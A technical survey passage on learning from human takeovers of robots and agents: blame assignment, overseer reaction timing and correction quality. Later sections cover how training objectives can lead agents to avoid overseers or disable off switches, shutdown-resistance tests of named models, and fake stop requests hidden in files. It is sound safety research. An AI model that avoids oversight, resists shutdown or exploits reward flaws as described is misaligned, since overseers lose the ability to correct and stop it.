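Every counterfactual calculation needs a model of the task and of how both parties would have behaved. The 2022 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues assumes that all of this is fully known, including the chance events in the episode. That is realistic for a card game between programs, but even the probability that a person will step in is mostly guesswork, which already limits the use of importance weighting. The 2021 paper found that replacing each party's true policy with a best guess typically gave a party too much blame, and the excess grew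 as the guesses got worse. It proposes calculating each party's blame under every plausible policy and assigning the lowest figure, although this leaves more of the failure unexplained.

Even perfect statistics would not establish what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that pushing a stuck plug works 50% of the time and twisting it works 80% of the time, and that the robot pushed and failed. The chance that twisting would have worked depends on which plugs each method works on. If every plug that resists pushing would go in with a twist, the chance is 100%. If some plugs are simply harder than others, so that any plug that would go in with a push would also go in with a twist, then twisting would work on 30 of every 50 plugs that resist pushing, and the chance is 60%. No experiment can decide between these possibilities, because nobody can both push and twist the same plug at the same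 moment.

Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming that circumstances favoring success with one action never count against it with another. For the plug, this gives 60%. The assumption requires putting the possible outcomes and actions in order, and in one simulation the wrong order led to large errors. The sepsis results were fairly stable when they tried five other orders. They acknowledge that real cases often violate such assumptions.

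The amount of computation required is another obstacle. With only two possible actions at each of ten steps, the plug episode has 1,024 versions to consider, and a robot arm has far more than two options. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search, like those in game-playing programs, to find causes without checking every possibility. The theory is also still changing. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how agents should choose their strategies if they know that someone will hold them responsible.

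Successful takeovers raise a different problem, because these definitions trace the causes of events that happened. If the overseer stops a robot arm just before it hits someone, there is no injury to trace, so the robot's dangerous movement gets no blame. One can instead ask what caused the person to remain unhurt, but the answer depends on whether the arm would have hit them. Triantafyllou and colleagues mention a similar puzzle, in which a bodyguard adds an antidote to a cup of coffee, and an assassin who never meant to kill anyone then poisons it only because the antidote is there. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, although the victim was never in danger. In the same way, an overcautious overseer could get credit for preventing injuries that would never have happened.

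Letting the robot continue in a random sample of cases helps somewhat. In the earlier log of 100 attempts, the robot's solo success rate of 20% on hard attempts suggests that it would have succeeded in about 6 of the 30 that the overseer took over. With the takeovers, 29 succeeded, so the overseer rescued about 23 attempts, though we can't tell from the log which ones.

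## How late people take over and how good their corrections are

Each training rule depends on assumptions about the overseer. RLIF penalizes the last step before a takeover, which makes sense if people react at once. RECAP automatically labels human corrections as positive, which makes sense if people correct well. HABC depends less on how quickly people react. Studies of people supervising robots, cars and software show how far these assumptions hold.

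### The two seconds before a takeover

The robot keeps moving while an overseer notices a problem, decides to act and reaches for the controls. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) found that their operator took about 2 seconds on average to react, during which the robot performed about 15 actions. The mistake therefore often comes earlier than the robot's last action before the takeover.

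Their system, Sirius, trains a robot arm to copy recorded actions, but puts the 15 actions before each takeover in a class of their own. It chooses a target share of the training for each class and weights every action accordingly:

weight = target share of the class / actual share of the class

Corrections get a target share of one half, and the actions just before a takeover get 0. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. For an invented log, the weights would be:

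| Class | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's other actions | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |
| 15 actions before a takeover | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks, including fitting gears onto shafts. It beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. When they treated the 15 actions like the robot's other actions, performance fell on the simulated tasks, which is direct evidence for leaving those 15 out. But they had only one operator per task, and another person might need a different window. In the plug episode, a three-step window removes exactly the tilt and the two pushes. A two-step window would leave the tilt in, and Sirius would train the robot to repeat it.

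Liu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the same log, with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for each step of a correction and −0.25 for each step in the stretch before a takeover. It did much worse than Sirius. They point out that the overseer had rescued every failing attempt, so the log contained only successes, and values are hard to estimate from successes alone.

Drivers seem to need about as long as robot operators. According to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, they respond to a car's takeover request in 2.72 seconds on average. In that paper's own road tests, the two cars issued the request only about half a second before leaving their lane. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of such studies, also measures response time from the request. An overseer who gets no request needs extra time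 to notice the problem. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, where the car gave no warning, drivers took over before the trial ended in 85.6% of the cases analyzed. Some of the milder failures may have ended before drivers could respond.

### Overseers who let errors build up

People also delay on purpose to see whether the agent will recover. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) saw this when people supervised simulated cars. Some overseers watched a small error grow in case the car corrected it, some reacted too slowly, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

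In their model, the overseer privately assigns a cost to each of the agent's actions, adds up the costs over a window of recent steps, and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance. Suppose the tilt and the two pushes in the plug episode each have a cost of 1 and the approach has a cost of 0. An overseer with a tolerance of 0.5 would take over right after the tilt, while one with a tolerance of 2.5 would wait until after step 6, as the overseer in the episode does.

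The learner sees neither the costs nor the tolerance. After a takeover, the person therefore rates how late it was on a scale from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that has already happened or that the person can't prevent. The method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), uses these ratings to compare stretches of behavior. If one stretch ended in a takeover, and another did not even though its overseer was at least as strict, the first must have cost more. LfDI trains a network to predict costs that fit these comparisons. If C<sub>i</sub> and C<sub>j</sub> are the total predicted costs of two stretches, the predicted probability that stretch *i* was the worse one is

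e<sup>C<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>C<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>C<sub>j</sub></sup>)

Steps 1 to 6 of the plug episode can be compared with six steps from an attempt with the same approach and no mistake. If the network gives the tilt and the pushes a penalty of 1 each, the totals are 3 and 0, and it predicts the right answer with a probability of 95%. If it penalizes the three approach steps instead, both totals are 3 and the probability is 50%. Training therefore shifts the penalties away from the approach steps, even though nobody marked where the mistake began. But if the tilt and the pushes always occur together, the comparison can't show how much of the penalty belongs to each.

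LfDI also adds random noise to the overseer's actions and trains the network to assign each altered action a penalty equal to the size of the noise. The policy then copies the corrections and avoids actions with high penalties, even in situations where nobody took over.

Zhu and colleagues compared LfDI with several methods, including HG-DAgger, the earlier method by Spencer and colleagues, and a method that learns costs by asking which of two stretches is better. People supervised the three driving tasks, and a program supervised a simulated humanoid:

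| | LfDI | HG-DAgger | Asking for preferences | Spencer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance (simulator units) | 928 | 510 | 513 | 130 |
| Highway: crashed or left the road | 34% | 85% | 83% | 100% |
| Roundabout: completed | 72.2% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 61.0% |
| Roundabout: crashed or left the road | 23.6% | 36.2% | 31.9% | 29.9% |
| Intersection: completed | 51.3% | 52.0% | 50.5% | 48.1% |
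| Intersection: crashed or left the road | 39.9% | 44.9% | 45.5% | 43.8% |
| Humanoid: reward | 3,863 | 3,344 | 3,739 | 2,433 |

LfDI has a large lead on the highway task. At the intersection, it completed no more drives than HG-DAgger but crashed somewhat less often. On the humanoid task, its lead over the preference method is well within the variation between results. The highway task also had the most takeovers, more than 2,200, so LfDI had more to learn from there.

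In tests on the highway task, the car went only 381 units and crashed 99% of the time without the noise training, so comparing stretches is not enough by itself. The distance also fell, to 706, when Zhu and colleagues replaced people's ratings with the degree of lateness they had asked those people for. These instructions produced some of the delay, which is a weakness of the study.

Zhu and colleagues tested Spencer and colleagues' method with either the last 5 or the last 30 steps before each takeover labeled bad. It did poorly with 30, which suggests that those steps include good actions as well as bad ones. They also trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of corrections for the humanoid. Its reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. Misplaced blame can't explain this drop, because HG-DAgger doesn't use anything from before a takeover.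 Late corrections are less useful because they show how to get out of trouble but not how to avoid it.

### What prompts people to step in

The Q-OIL study shows in the most detail what people react to. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people, all familiar with remote control, supervise a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 transitions in the 24 runs. The researchers then trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function to score what happened in the runs.

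The robot's recent progress, meaning the change in value over the preceding steps, explained the takeovers, but the quality of its current action did not. Progress was lower before takeovers for every participant.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model of the overseer. A takeover is likely when

V(now) − V(*k* steps ago) < δ

and less likely otherwise. The values that best predicted real takeovers were *k* = 9 and δ = −0.158. Since δ is negative, the fitted model reacts to a setback, although the paper mostly describes the trigger as a stall. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a robot 10 steps from its goal has a value of about 0.90. To trigger the model, it would have to slip back to about 30 steps from the goal, where the value is 0.74.

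On data that they had held back, the model did better than the alternatives:

| Model of the overseer | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to lost progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Reacts to one bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Takes over at random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Even so, about five in six of its predicted takeovers were false alarms. According to the study's protocol, participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or "making insufficient progress". If they were told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions.

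A second test used the trial in which four people supervised six learning methods. The researchers ranked the methods by final success over its 48 runs, then repeated the comparison with simulated overseers. Rank agreement is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of methods. The progress model produced exactly the same order as people, so ρ was 1. That sounds more conclusive than it is. Swapping two neighboring methods would lower ρ only to 0.94, and with four people the true order is itself uncertain. RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed in that trial, so their order relative to each other means little. Two others were versions of Q-OIL. Both of the trial's tasks were also among the three from which the researchers had fitted the model, so the result doesn't show that the model would rank new methods correctly on new tasks.

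*MILE* models the decision from the current state alone. The person compares their own action with the one they expect from the robot, since they have to decide before seeing it move:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of own action − value of expected action − c)

Here *c* is the effort of taking over, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a number into a probability. With *c* at 1, the probability of a takeover is 84% if the person's action is better by 2 and 16% if it is no better. MILE fits the person's expectations and the robot's policy together, so it also learns from steps where nobody took over. A real robot arm trained with MILE reached 80% success at fitting an eight-sided block through a hole after four rounds of three attempts each, while the rival methods improved little. In a test with ten people, MILE also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did.

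But an overseer who behaved as MILE assumes would probably take over at step 5 of the plug episode, as soon as the plug was tilted and the agent was likely to keep pushing. Because the overseer waits until step 7, MILE infers that pushing was acceptable. The paper lists this as a limitation, noting that people may wait for a robot to fail in a way they can still fix.

A larger data set suggests that progress is not the only trigger for takeovers. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analyzed 3,585 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm put shapes into holes. A network that used seven features of the arm's motion predicted takeovers better than one that used only the efficiency of its path. Removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions, except when the data included the very latest corrections. People may care more about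 whether the arm is moving as they expect than about how close it is to the goal. This doesn't contradict the Q-OIL study, because distance is not the same as a recent change in value. The researchers conclude that people respond to the history of a motion, but their experiment doesn't test this, because both networks saw the history.

### Expectations and disagreements

How long people wait also depends on what they think of the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people each supervise 64 attempts at the same shape task. For half of them, the robot's planned motion would have succeeded 25% of the time, and for the others 75%. The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and correct it later. Unless its motion was deliberately misleading, they corrected it earlier:

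| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failing attempts that people left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Sound attempts that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at takeover, efficient motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |

The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with a weak one. Zhu and colleagues assumed the reverse, that overseers grow more tolerant as an agent improves. Both could be true, because no robot in the 2025 study improved and nobody supervised one for more than about an hour. Either way, a fixed reaction window will become less accurate if the robot's skill changes during training.

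People may take over from a software agent for reasons other than a mistake. In the web sessions recorded for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, people stepped in to fix errors and break loops, but also to deal with captchas and awkward menus. Some realized only while watching that they had a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste. Others took control in advance because they feared an error they couldn't undo. Observers may also disagree on when to step in. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three people to mark where someone should have interrupted a coding agent during one 56-step run. They marked 8, 6 and 15 steps, with no step common to all three. One run is too little to generalize from, but it suggests that different overseers could penalize the same behavior very differently.

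### How good the corrections are

In the Q-OIL study, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated that the task would take an average of 3.16 times as many steps after an action in a correction as after the best possible action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in people's demonstrations. Progress over a whole correction was usually slower than an expert's, and 30.1% of corrections left the robot further from its goal than when the person took over.

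These scores come from a learned value function, which may underrate a sensible strategy that is rare in its training data. The participants also worked from two camera views on a screen, which probably made them clumsier than someone standing next to a robot. Still, the finding fits the hesitation *ROVE* observed in operators of a real humanoid.

### Consequences for the credit rules

When a rule penalizes takeovers, a late reaction shifts blame toward the wrong steps. If the mistake came 15 actions before the takeover, RLIF gives it a return of −0.87 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only −0.23 with a factor of 0.9. The higher factor is safer, but it also blames the good steps before the mistake almost as much as the mistake itself.

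Undeserved penalties also become more common as the robot improves. At the rates in the 2025 shape study, 100 attempts by the weak robot would lead to about 67 necessary takeovers and fewer than one unnecessary takeover. The same number of attempts by the competent robot would lead to about 24 necessary takeovers and 7 unnecessary ones, so almost a quarter of its penalties would be for attempts that were going to succeed.

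The evidence on the quality of corrections suggests that they should not all be labeled as good. In the Q-OIL study, the person's action was no better than the robot's in 30–48% of cases. It is safer to score corrections by their advantage, as *ROVE* does, or to give them a small bonus that the task reward can outweigh, though neither method compensates for people taking over late.

Cutting the episode at the control boundary avoids both misplaced blame and undeserved penalties, but it wastes data. At 15 actions every 2 seconds, a robot that works for a minute before a takeover performs 450 actions. Sirius drops the last 15, while HABC leaves all 450 unlabeled. Sirius's results suggest that the other 435 are worth keeping on the whole, though some may be poor.

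Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, argue that a robot's actions can be poor even when nobody takes over and the attempt succeeds. Their method, SeRA, keeps the recorded situations but replaces the actions with ones from later versions of the policy, which have learned from more corrections. It accepts a new action if successive versions agree on it, then trains the policy toward a region around that action in case it is slightly wrong. A real robot succeeded at picking tomatoes 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the same method without this step and with the same human feedback. For the plug robot, SeRA could use a later policy to replace the action at step 4 with keeping the plug straight, so steps 1 to 6 would become useful without anyone dividing the credit for them. This works only once the policy has improved, because versions that share a mistake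 will also agree.

### An experiment to separate the rules

None of these studies compared the three kinds of rule on one log of human takeovers in which the time of each mistake was known. A designer could create such a log by making the plug robot tilt the plug at a recorded step in a random half of its attempts, while people supervise as they like. The designer would delay the controls by a second or two in some randomly chosen attempts, and use a clumsier controller to carry out the correction in others. The designer would then use each rule to train a separate copy of the robot on the same log, and test the copies without human help.

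If timing is the main weakness of takeover penalties, RLIF should get worse as the added delay grows. HABC should get worse only because it copies late corrections, which the designer could check by retraining it without them. Clumsy corrections should damage RECAP's automatic labels most and RLIF little. Removing most of the demonstrations should hurt HABC most, since it would have few other examples of a good approach. In a further random share of attempts, the overseer would not step in. The designer could use those attempts to measure how much a tilt lowers the robot's chance of success when it works alone, then compare each rule's average score for tilting with that figure.

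## Whether the agent learns to avoid mistakes or to avoid the overseer

An agent can cause fewer takeovers by making fewer mistakes, or by making the overseer less able or less likely to step in. The number of takeovers falls either way, so it is not enough to determine which of the two the agent has learned. Langlois and Everitt analyzed how the outcome depends on the learning algorithm, extending the work on safe interruptibility to any difference between the action an agent chooses and the action that takes place.

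### The chosen policy and the executed policy

Langlois and Everitt add one function to the standard model of reinforcement learning:

P<sub>A</sub>(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The policy the agent intends, π, is the virtual policy, and the empirical policy describes what actually happens. Without overrides, the two are the same. In the earlier figures for step 7 of the plug episode, the robot's virtual policy straightens the plug with a probability of 0.1. The overseer takes over three times in four, which raises the probability to 0.625 under the empirical policy.

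Because P<sub>A</sub> can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who examines the agent's network before letting it act. It covers damaged motors and random exploration too, and nothing in the mathematics distinguishes an overseer from a mechanical fault.

An agent can respond to overrides by steering toward states where overrides hamper it less, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also choose its current action to avoid triggering an override, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. Despite the names, the response can be harmless. For example, a robot that stops tilting plugs because tilting makes the human take over is also avoiding an override.

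### Four objectives

Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives that lead to the same policy in an ordinary decision process but not when someone can override the agent. Direct reward maximization looks for the policy with the highest expected return from the actions that take place:

E[R<sub>0</sub> + γR<sub>1</sub> + γ²R<sub>2</sub> + ...]

The other three look for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

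and then choose the action with the highest value. They differ only in the next action, a′:

| Objective | Next action a′ | Algorithm | Converges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Not used | Evolution strategies | The best policy given the overrides |
| Bellman optimality | The highest-valued action | Q-learning | The best policy if there were no overrides |
| Virtual policy value | Drawn from the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa | The same policy as Q-learning |
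| Empirical policy value | The action that takes place | Empirical Sarsa | A policy that allows for later overrides but not for one at the current step |

Virtual Sarsa is the same idea as Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Evolution strategies try many policies and keep adjusting toward the ones that get the most reward. They can get stuck on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

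P<sub>A</sub> doesn't appear in Q-learning's equation, so the solution can't depend on it. Like Orseau and Armstrong's result, this result holds only if every action keeps occurring in every state.

Empirical Sarsa may have no stable policy to converge to. In one example, action 1 is worth 2. Action 3 is worth at least 2.8 unless the agent always chooses it, in which case an override replaces it and its value falls to −0.8. The agent should therefore learn to always choose action 3, then abandon it once the overrides begin. An overseer who steps in only after a bad habit is established could cause the same instability.

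### The three-state experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small environment with three states. In the first state, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function:

| | Complete the task | Exploit the flaw |
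|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Real task | 2 | 3 |

Whenever the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor checks its policy. If the check shows that the agent would exploit the flaw, the supervisor forces it to abort, which gives it a reward of −3. Each algorithm had 100 training runs of ten million steps, and all 100 ended with the same policy.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor stopped them every time. This policy earns −2.6 on average, allowing for the 10% chance of landing in the simulation. Empirical Sarsa also tried to exploit the flaw wherever it was, but it expected to lose 3 in the real task, so it chose the simulation, which earns 0.6 on average. Choosing the real task and always completing it properly would have earned 1.8. Direct reward maximization fully accounted for the supervision and earned the most,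 but it did not behave as the supervisor wanted.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four algorithms here, even though these two earn the least reward. Both keep making the mistake openly, so the supervisor can see that the reward function is flawed.

### The off switch and the whisky

They also used two grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the off-switch world, the agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On one square, there is a 50% chance that an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables the interruption, but the designer wants it not to use the button.

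In the whisky world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the gold and 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. If it drinks, 90% of its later moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The designer wants it to walk around the flask. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid and biased the random moves away from the gold.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
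|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm behaved wrongly in one of the two worlds. In both, something replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Q-learning does not allow for this, so it counts the 5 points for the whisky and values the remaining steps as if the agent will then walk straight to the gold. The designer wants one kind of override and not the other, but the data don't include that preference.

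The designer can control whether the agent learns from a changed action by choosing which action to log. If the log pairs each outcome with the action the agent chose, Q-learning treats the random moves that follow drinking whisky as a sign that its actions have become unreliable, and learns that whisky makes the gold harder to reach. If the log instead pairs each outcome with the action that was executed, Q-learning ignores the override. A designer can therefore train the agent to avoid the whisky and ignore the off switch by logging chosen actions for the first and executed actions for the second. In the *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests, Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, ignored the off switch only because the researchers had changed it to learn from the executed action.

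A slipping gripper is part of the plug robot's task, so the log should pair a slip with the command the robot gave. A takeover is not part of the task, so the log should pair it with what the overseer did. This works only if the override depends on just the state and the chosen action, not on the robot's whole policy.

### Why on-policy and off-policy is the wrong distinction

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed such results to whether an algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it is following. Its experiments were consistent with this explanation. Rainbow, which is off-policy, left the button alone, while A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, learned to press it. Rainbow also drank the whisky, but an on-policy version that used Sarsa's update did not.

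Langlois and Everitt show that what an agent learns depends on its objective, including which next action goes into the update, rather than on whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, but they behaved differently in the three-state experiment.

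A result in *AI Safety Gridworlds* supports this. To speed up learning, Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps before it uses an estimate of later rewards. With three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those rewards reflected the random moves. A developer who turns on this routine speed-up could therefore lose Q-learning's indifference to overrides.

### What this means for penalties and omissions

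Q-learning is unaffected by overrides of its actions, but it does learn from its reward. RLIF and HACO put the takeover itself into the training signal, so the proof doesn't cover them. Suppose that the detour to the button reduces the agent's reward by 4 points. Without a penalty for interruptions, Q-learning won't learn to take the detour. If each interruption also carries a penalty of 10 points, the agent loses an extra 5 points on average by taking the corridor, and the detour becomes worthwhile.

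A takeover penalty is therefore safest when the agent can reduce takeovers only by doing better work. This is roughly true of a plug robot with a person standing over it, but less so of a software agent that exchanges messages with its overseer. WHIRL keeps predicted takeovers out of its value function, so it still discourages actions that would immediately trigger a takeover but gives the robot little reason to seek out states where takeovers are rarer.

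HABC gives the agent no reason to avoid the overseer, because it leaves out the agent's steps before a takeover. That also removes a reason to avoid the mistakes that led to it. Training on large language models shows how far this can go. Developers have to decide what to do with answers that reach a length limit and get cut off, and many leave them out. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, analyzed the consequences. If *P* is the chance that the model finishes, then

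average reward = P × (average when finished) + (1 − P) × (average when cut off)

They prove that if neither the policy nor an accurate critic learns from the cut-off answers, training improves only the average score of finished answers. A model that finishes 90% of its answers and gets half of those right succeeds 45% of the time. One that finishes 20% and gets 80% of those right succeeds only 16% of the time, but this training favors it because its finished answers are right more often.

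The same thing happened when Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 coding problems. The finished answers got better, but the share of answers cut off approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. Of the three methods they compared, the best kept cut-off answers in the critic's data and left them out only when updating the policy, though cut-offs still jumped at about step 160. Suppose half the answers finish, 60% of those succeed and earn 1, and all other answers earn 0. A critic trained on every answer predicts 0.3, so finished answers get an average credit of 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.6, so their average credit is 0.

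HABC's success critic has the same gap, because it learns only from stretches that no takeover followed. HABC copies recorded actions, so it would probably drift more slowly. Counting takeovers as failures in the critic's data would close the gap, but it would also bring back the agent's reason to avoid the overseer, whom it may be able to influence. Counting length-limit cutoffs as failures doesn't create this problem for language models, because a model can't influence its length limit.

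### When leaving interruptions out helps

Other studies suggest a compromise, which is to leave cut-off answers out of training when the length limit is tight and penalize them when it is generous. *DAPO* (2025) recommended leaving them out because a penalty can punish sound reasoning just for being long. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) found that leaving them out led to more cut-offs, whereas giving them a negative reward taught the model to repeat itself less. The length limit may explain the disagreement. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), leaving them out worked best in the earlier training stages, which had shorter limits, but not in the last, where the limit was 32,000 tokens. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that leaving them out had clear benefits at 8,000 tokens but made answers longer at 20,000. A tight limit cuts off many good answers, but an answer that exceeds a generous limit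 is more likely to be rambling or repetitive.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) acted on this difference by leaving out cut-off answers only if they met certain conditions, such as not being repetitive. Training was more stable than when it left out all of them or none. The equivalent for takeovers would be to leave out those not caused by a mistake and count the rest, which requires a log of why the overseer stepped in.

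### Policy gradients and overrides

Langlois and Everitt report little about policy gradients, the methods developers usually use to train large language models. They tested one such method, REINFORCE, on a single choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favored the action the policy was least likely to choose. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa settled on the action worth 1 and earned −0.46 on average, while the evolution strategy earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54. They note that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the others and leave the explanation to future work. One likely reason is that its update treats the executed action as the agent's own choice.

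Language model training usually masks the user's text, which optimizes the agent for its joint success with the user. This amounts to maximizing reward with the overrides included. In theory, such a model therefore has an incentive to take the overseer into account, as long as the overseer reacts to what is in the transcript. A2C's use of the button is consistent with this. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which reworks Langlois and Everitt's model in causal terms, also concludes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about how others override it. Q-learning's indifference to overrides is a side effect of its update rule, so we have no reason to expect it from a large model trained in another way.

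Overrides needn't disrupt policy-gradient training, however. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) cut short overlong reasoning by inserting a phrase that told the model to answer. Training improved predictably over 100,000 hours of processor time, and a length penalty worked no better than the interruptions. They did not measure whether the model learned to anticipate interruptions. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models that were already trained. When they ended the reasoning early, the models often continued it inside the answer, which could become ten times as long.

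### How trained models respond to being stopped

There is more evidence on how finished models respond to shutdown than on what in their training caused those responses. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), an early questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues in 2023 found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback.

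Later tests looked at actions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which some leading models kept working on a task despite a warning that they were about to be shut down. Clearer instructions removed most of this behavior, and most of what remained came from one of the thirteen models. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) eliminated the behavior in their tests by clarifying the instructions further. They attribute it to ambiguity rather than a wish to survive, but don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that the researchers who ran the original experiment suspect reinforcement learning teaches some models to put finishing tasks first. That would fit the theory, but testing it would require training the same model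 in different ways.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider range of tasks. The researchers took recordings of software agents at work, inserted a request to stop at a random point, and recorded what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the models didn't comply in 0.8% of responses on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

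Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature check, and hid fake stop requests in files that the models read. On Terminal-Bench 2, the results were:

| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
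| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance therefore seems to be doubt about who is asking, and models that stop readily for anyone can easily be stopped with a forged request. Doubt doesn't explain all of it, because in the developer sessions, 60.8% of the responses that didn't comply came after the check had confirmed the request. In about a quarter, the model's stated reason was that the task took priority, though that may not be the real cause.

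The model in these trials can decline a request, whereas a takeover happens whatever the agent chooses. The trials also begin only once the request has arrived, so an agent that had kept its operator from ever making one would count as fully compliant. An agent could learn that kind of avoidance from a takeover penalty.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a large model under human takeovers with different credit rules and then measured whether it avoided oversight. The closest is *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which changed the reward so that agents would be neutral about how long an episode lasts, then tested language models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama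 model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama, according to the paper's summary. This is early evidence that the choice of reward can change how a large model behaves toward shutdown, even though its training lacks the built-in indifference of Q-learning.

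## Who answers for harm after control has changed hands

After an injury, courts and regulators have to decide who should pay and whether anyone deserves punishment.

On one view, whoever was in control at the moment of harm answers for it. On the other, the company that decided when and how a person would have to take over answers for any harm that a better handoff design would have prevented.

### Control or design

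The best argument for the first view is that the person in control is often the only one who can still prevent the harm. An engineer who wrote the steering software two years earlier can't brake the car. The rule is also easy to know in advance. If drivers could count on sharing the blame with the manufacturer whenever software was steering, they would have less reason to watch the road.

The argument for the second view is that the designer decides, before any handoff, how long a person has to sit and watch, how much warning they will get, and whether the system will run on roads it can't handle. People tend to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. The designer can improve the handoff for every user at once, while each driver can only try harder to stay alert.

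*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on the person nearest to it, even if they had little real control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that blaming them obscures how the automation had shaped their situation.

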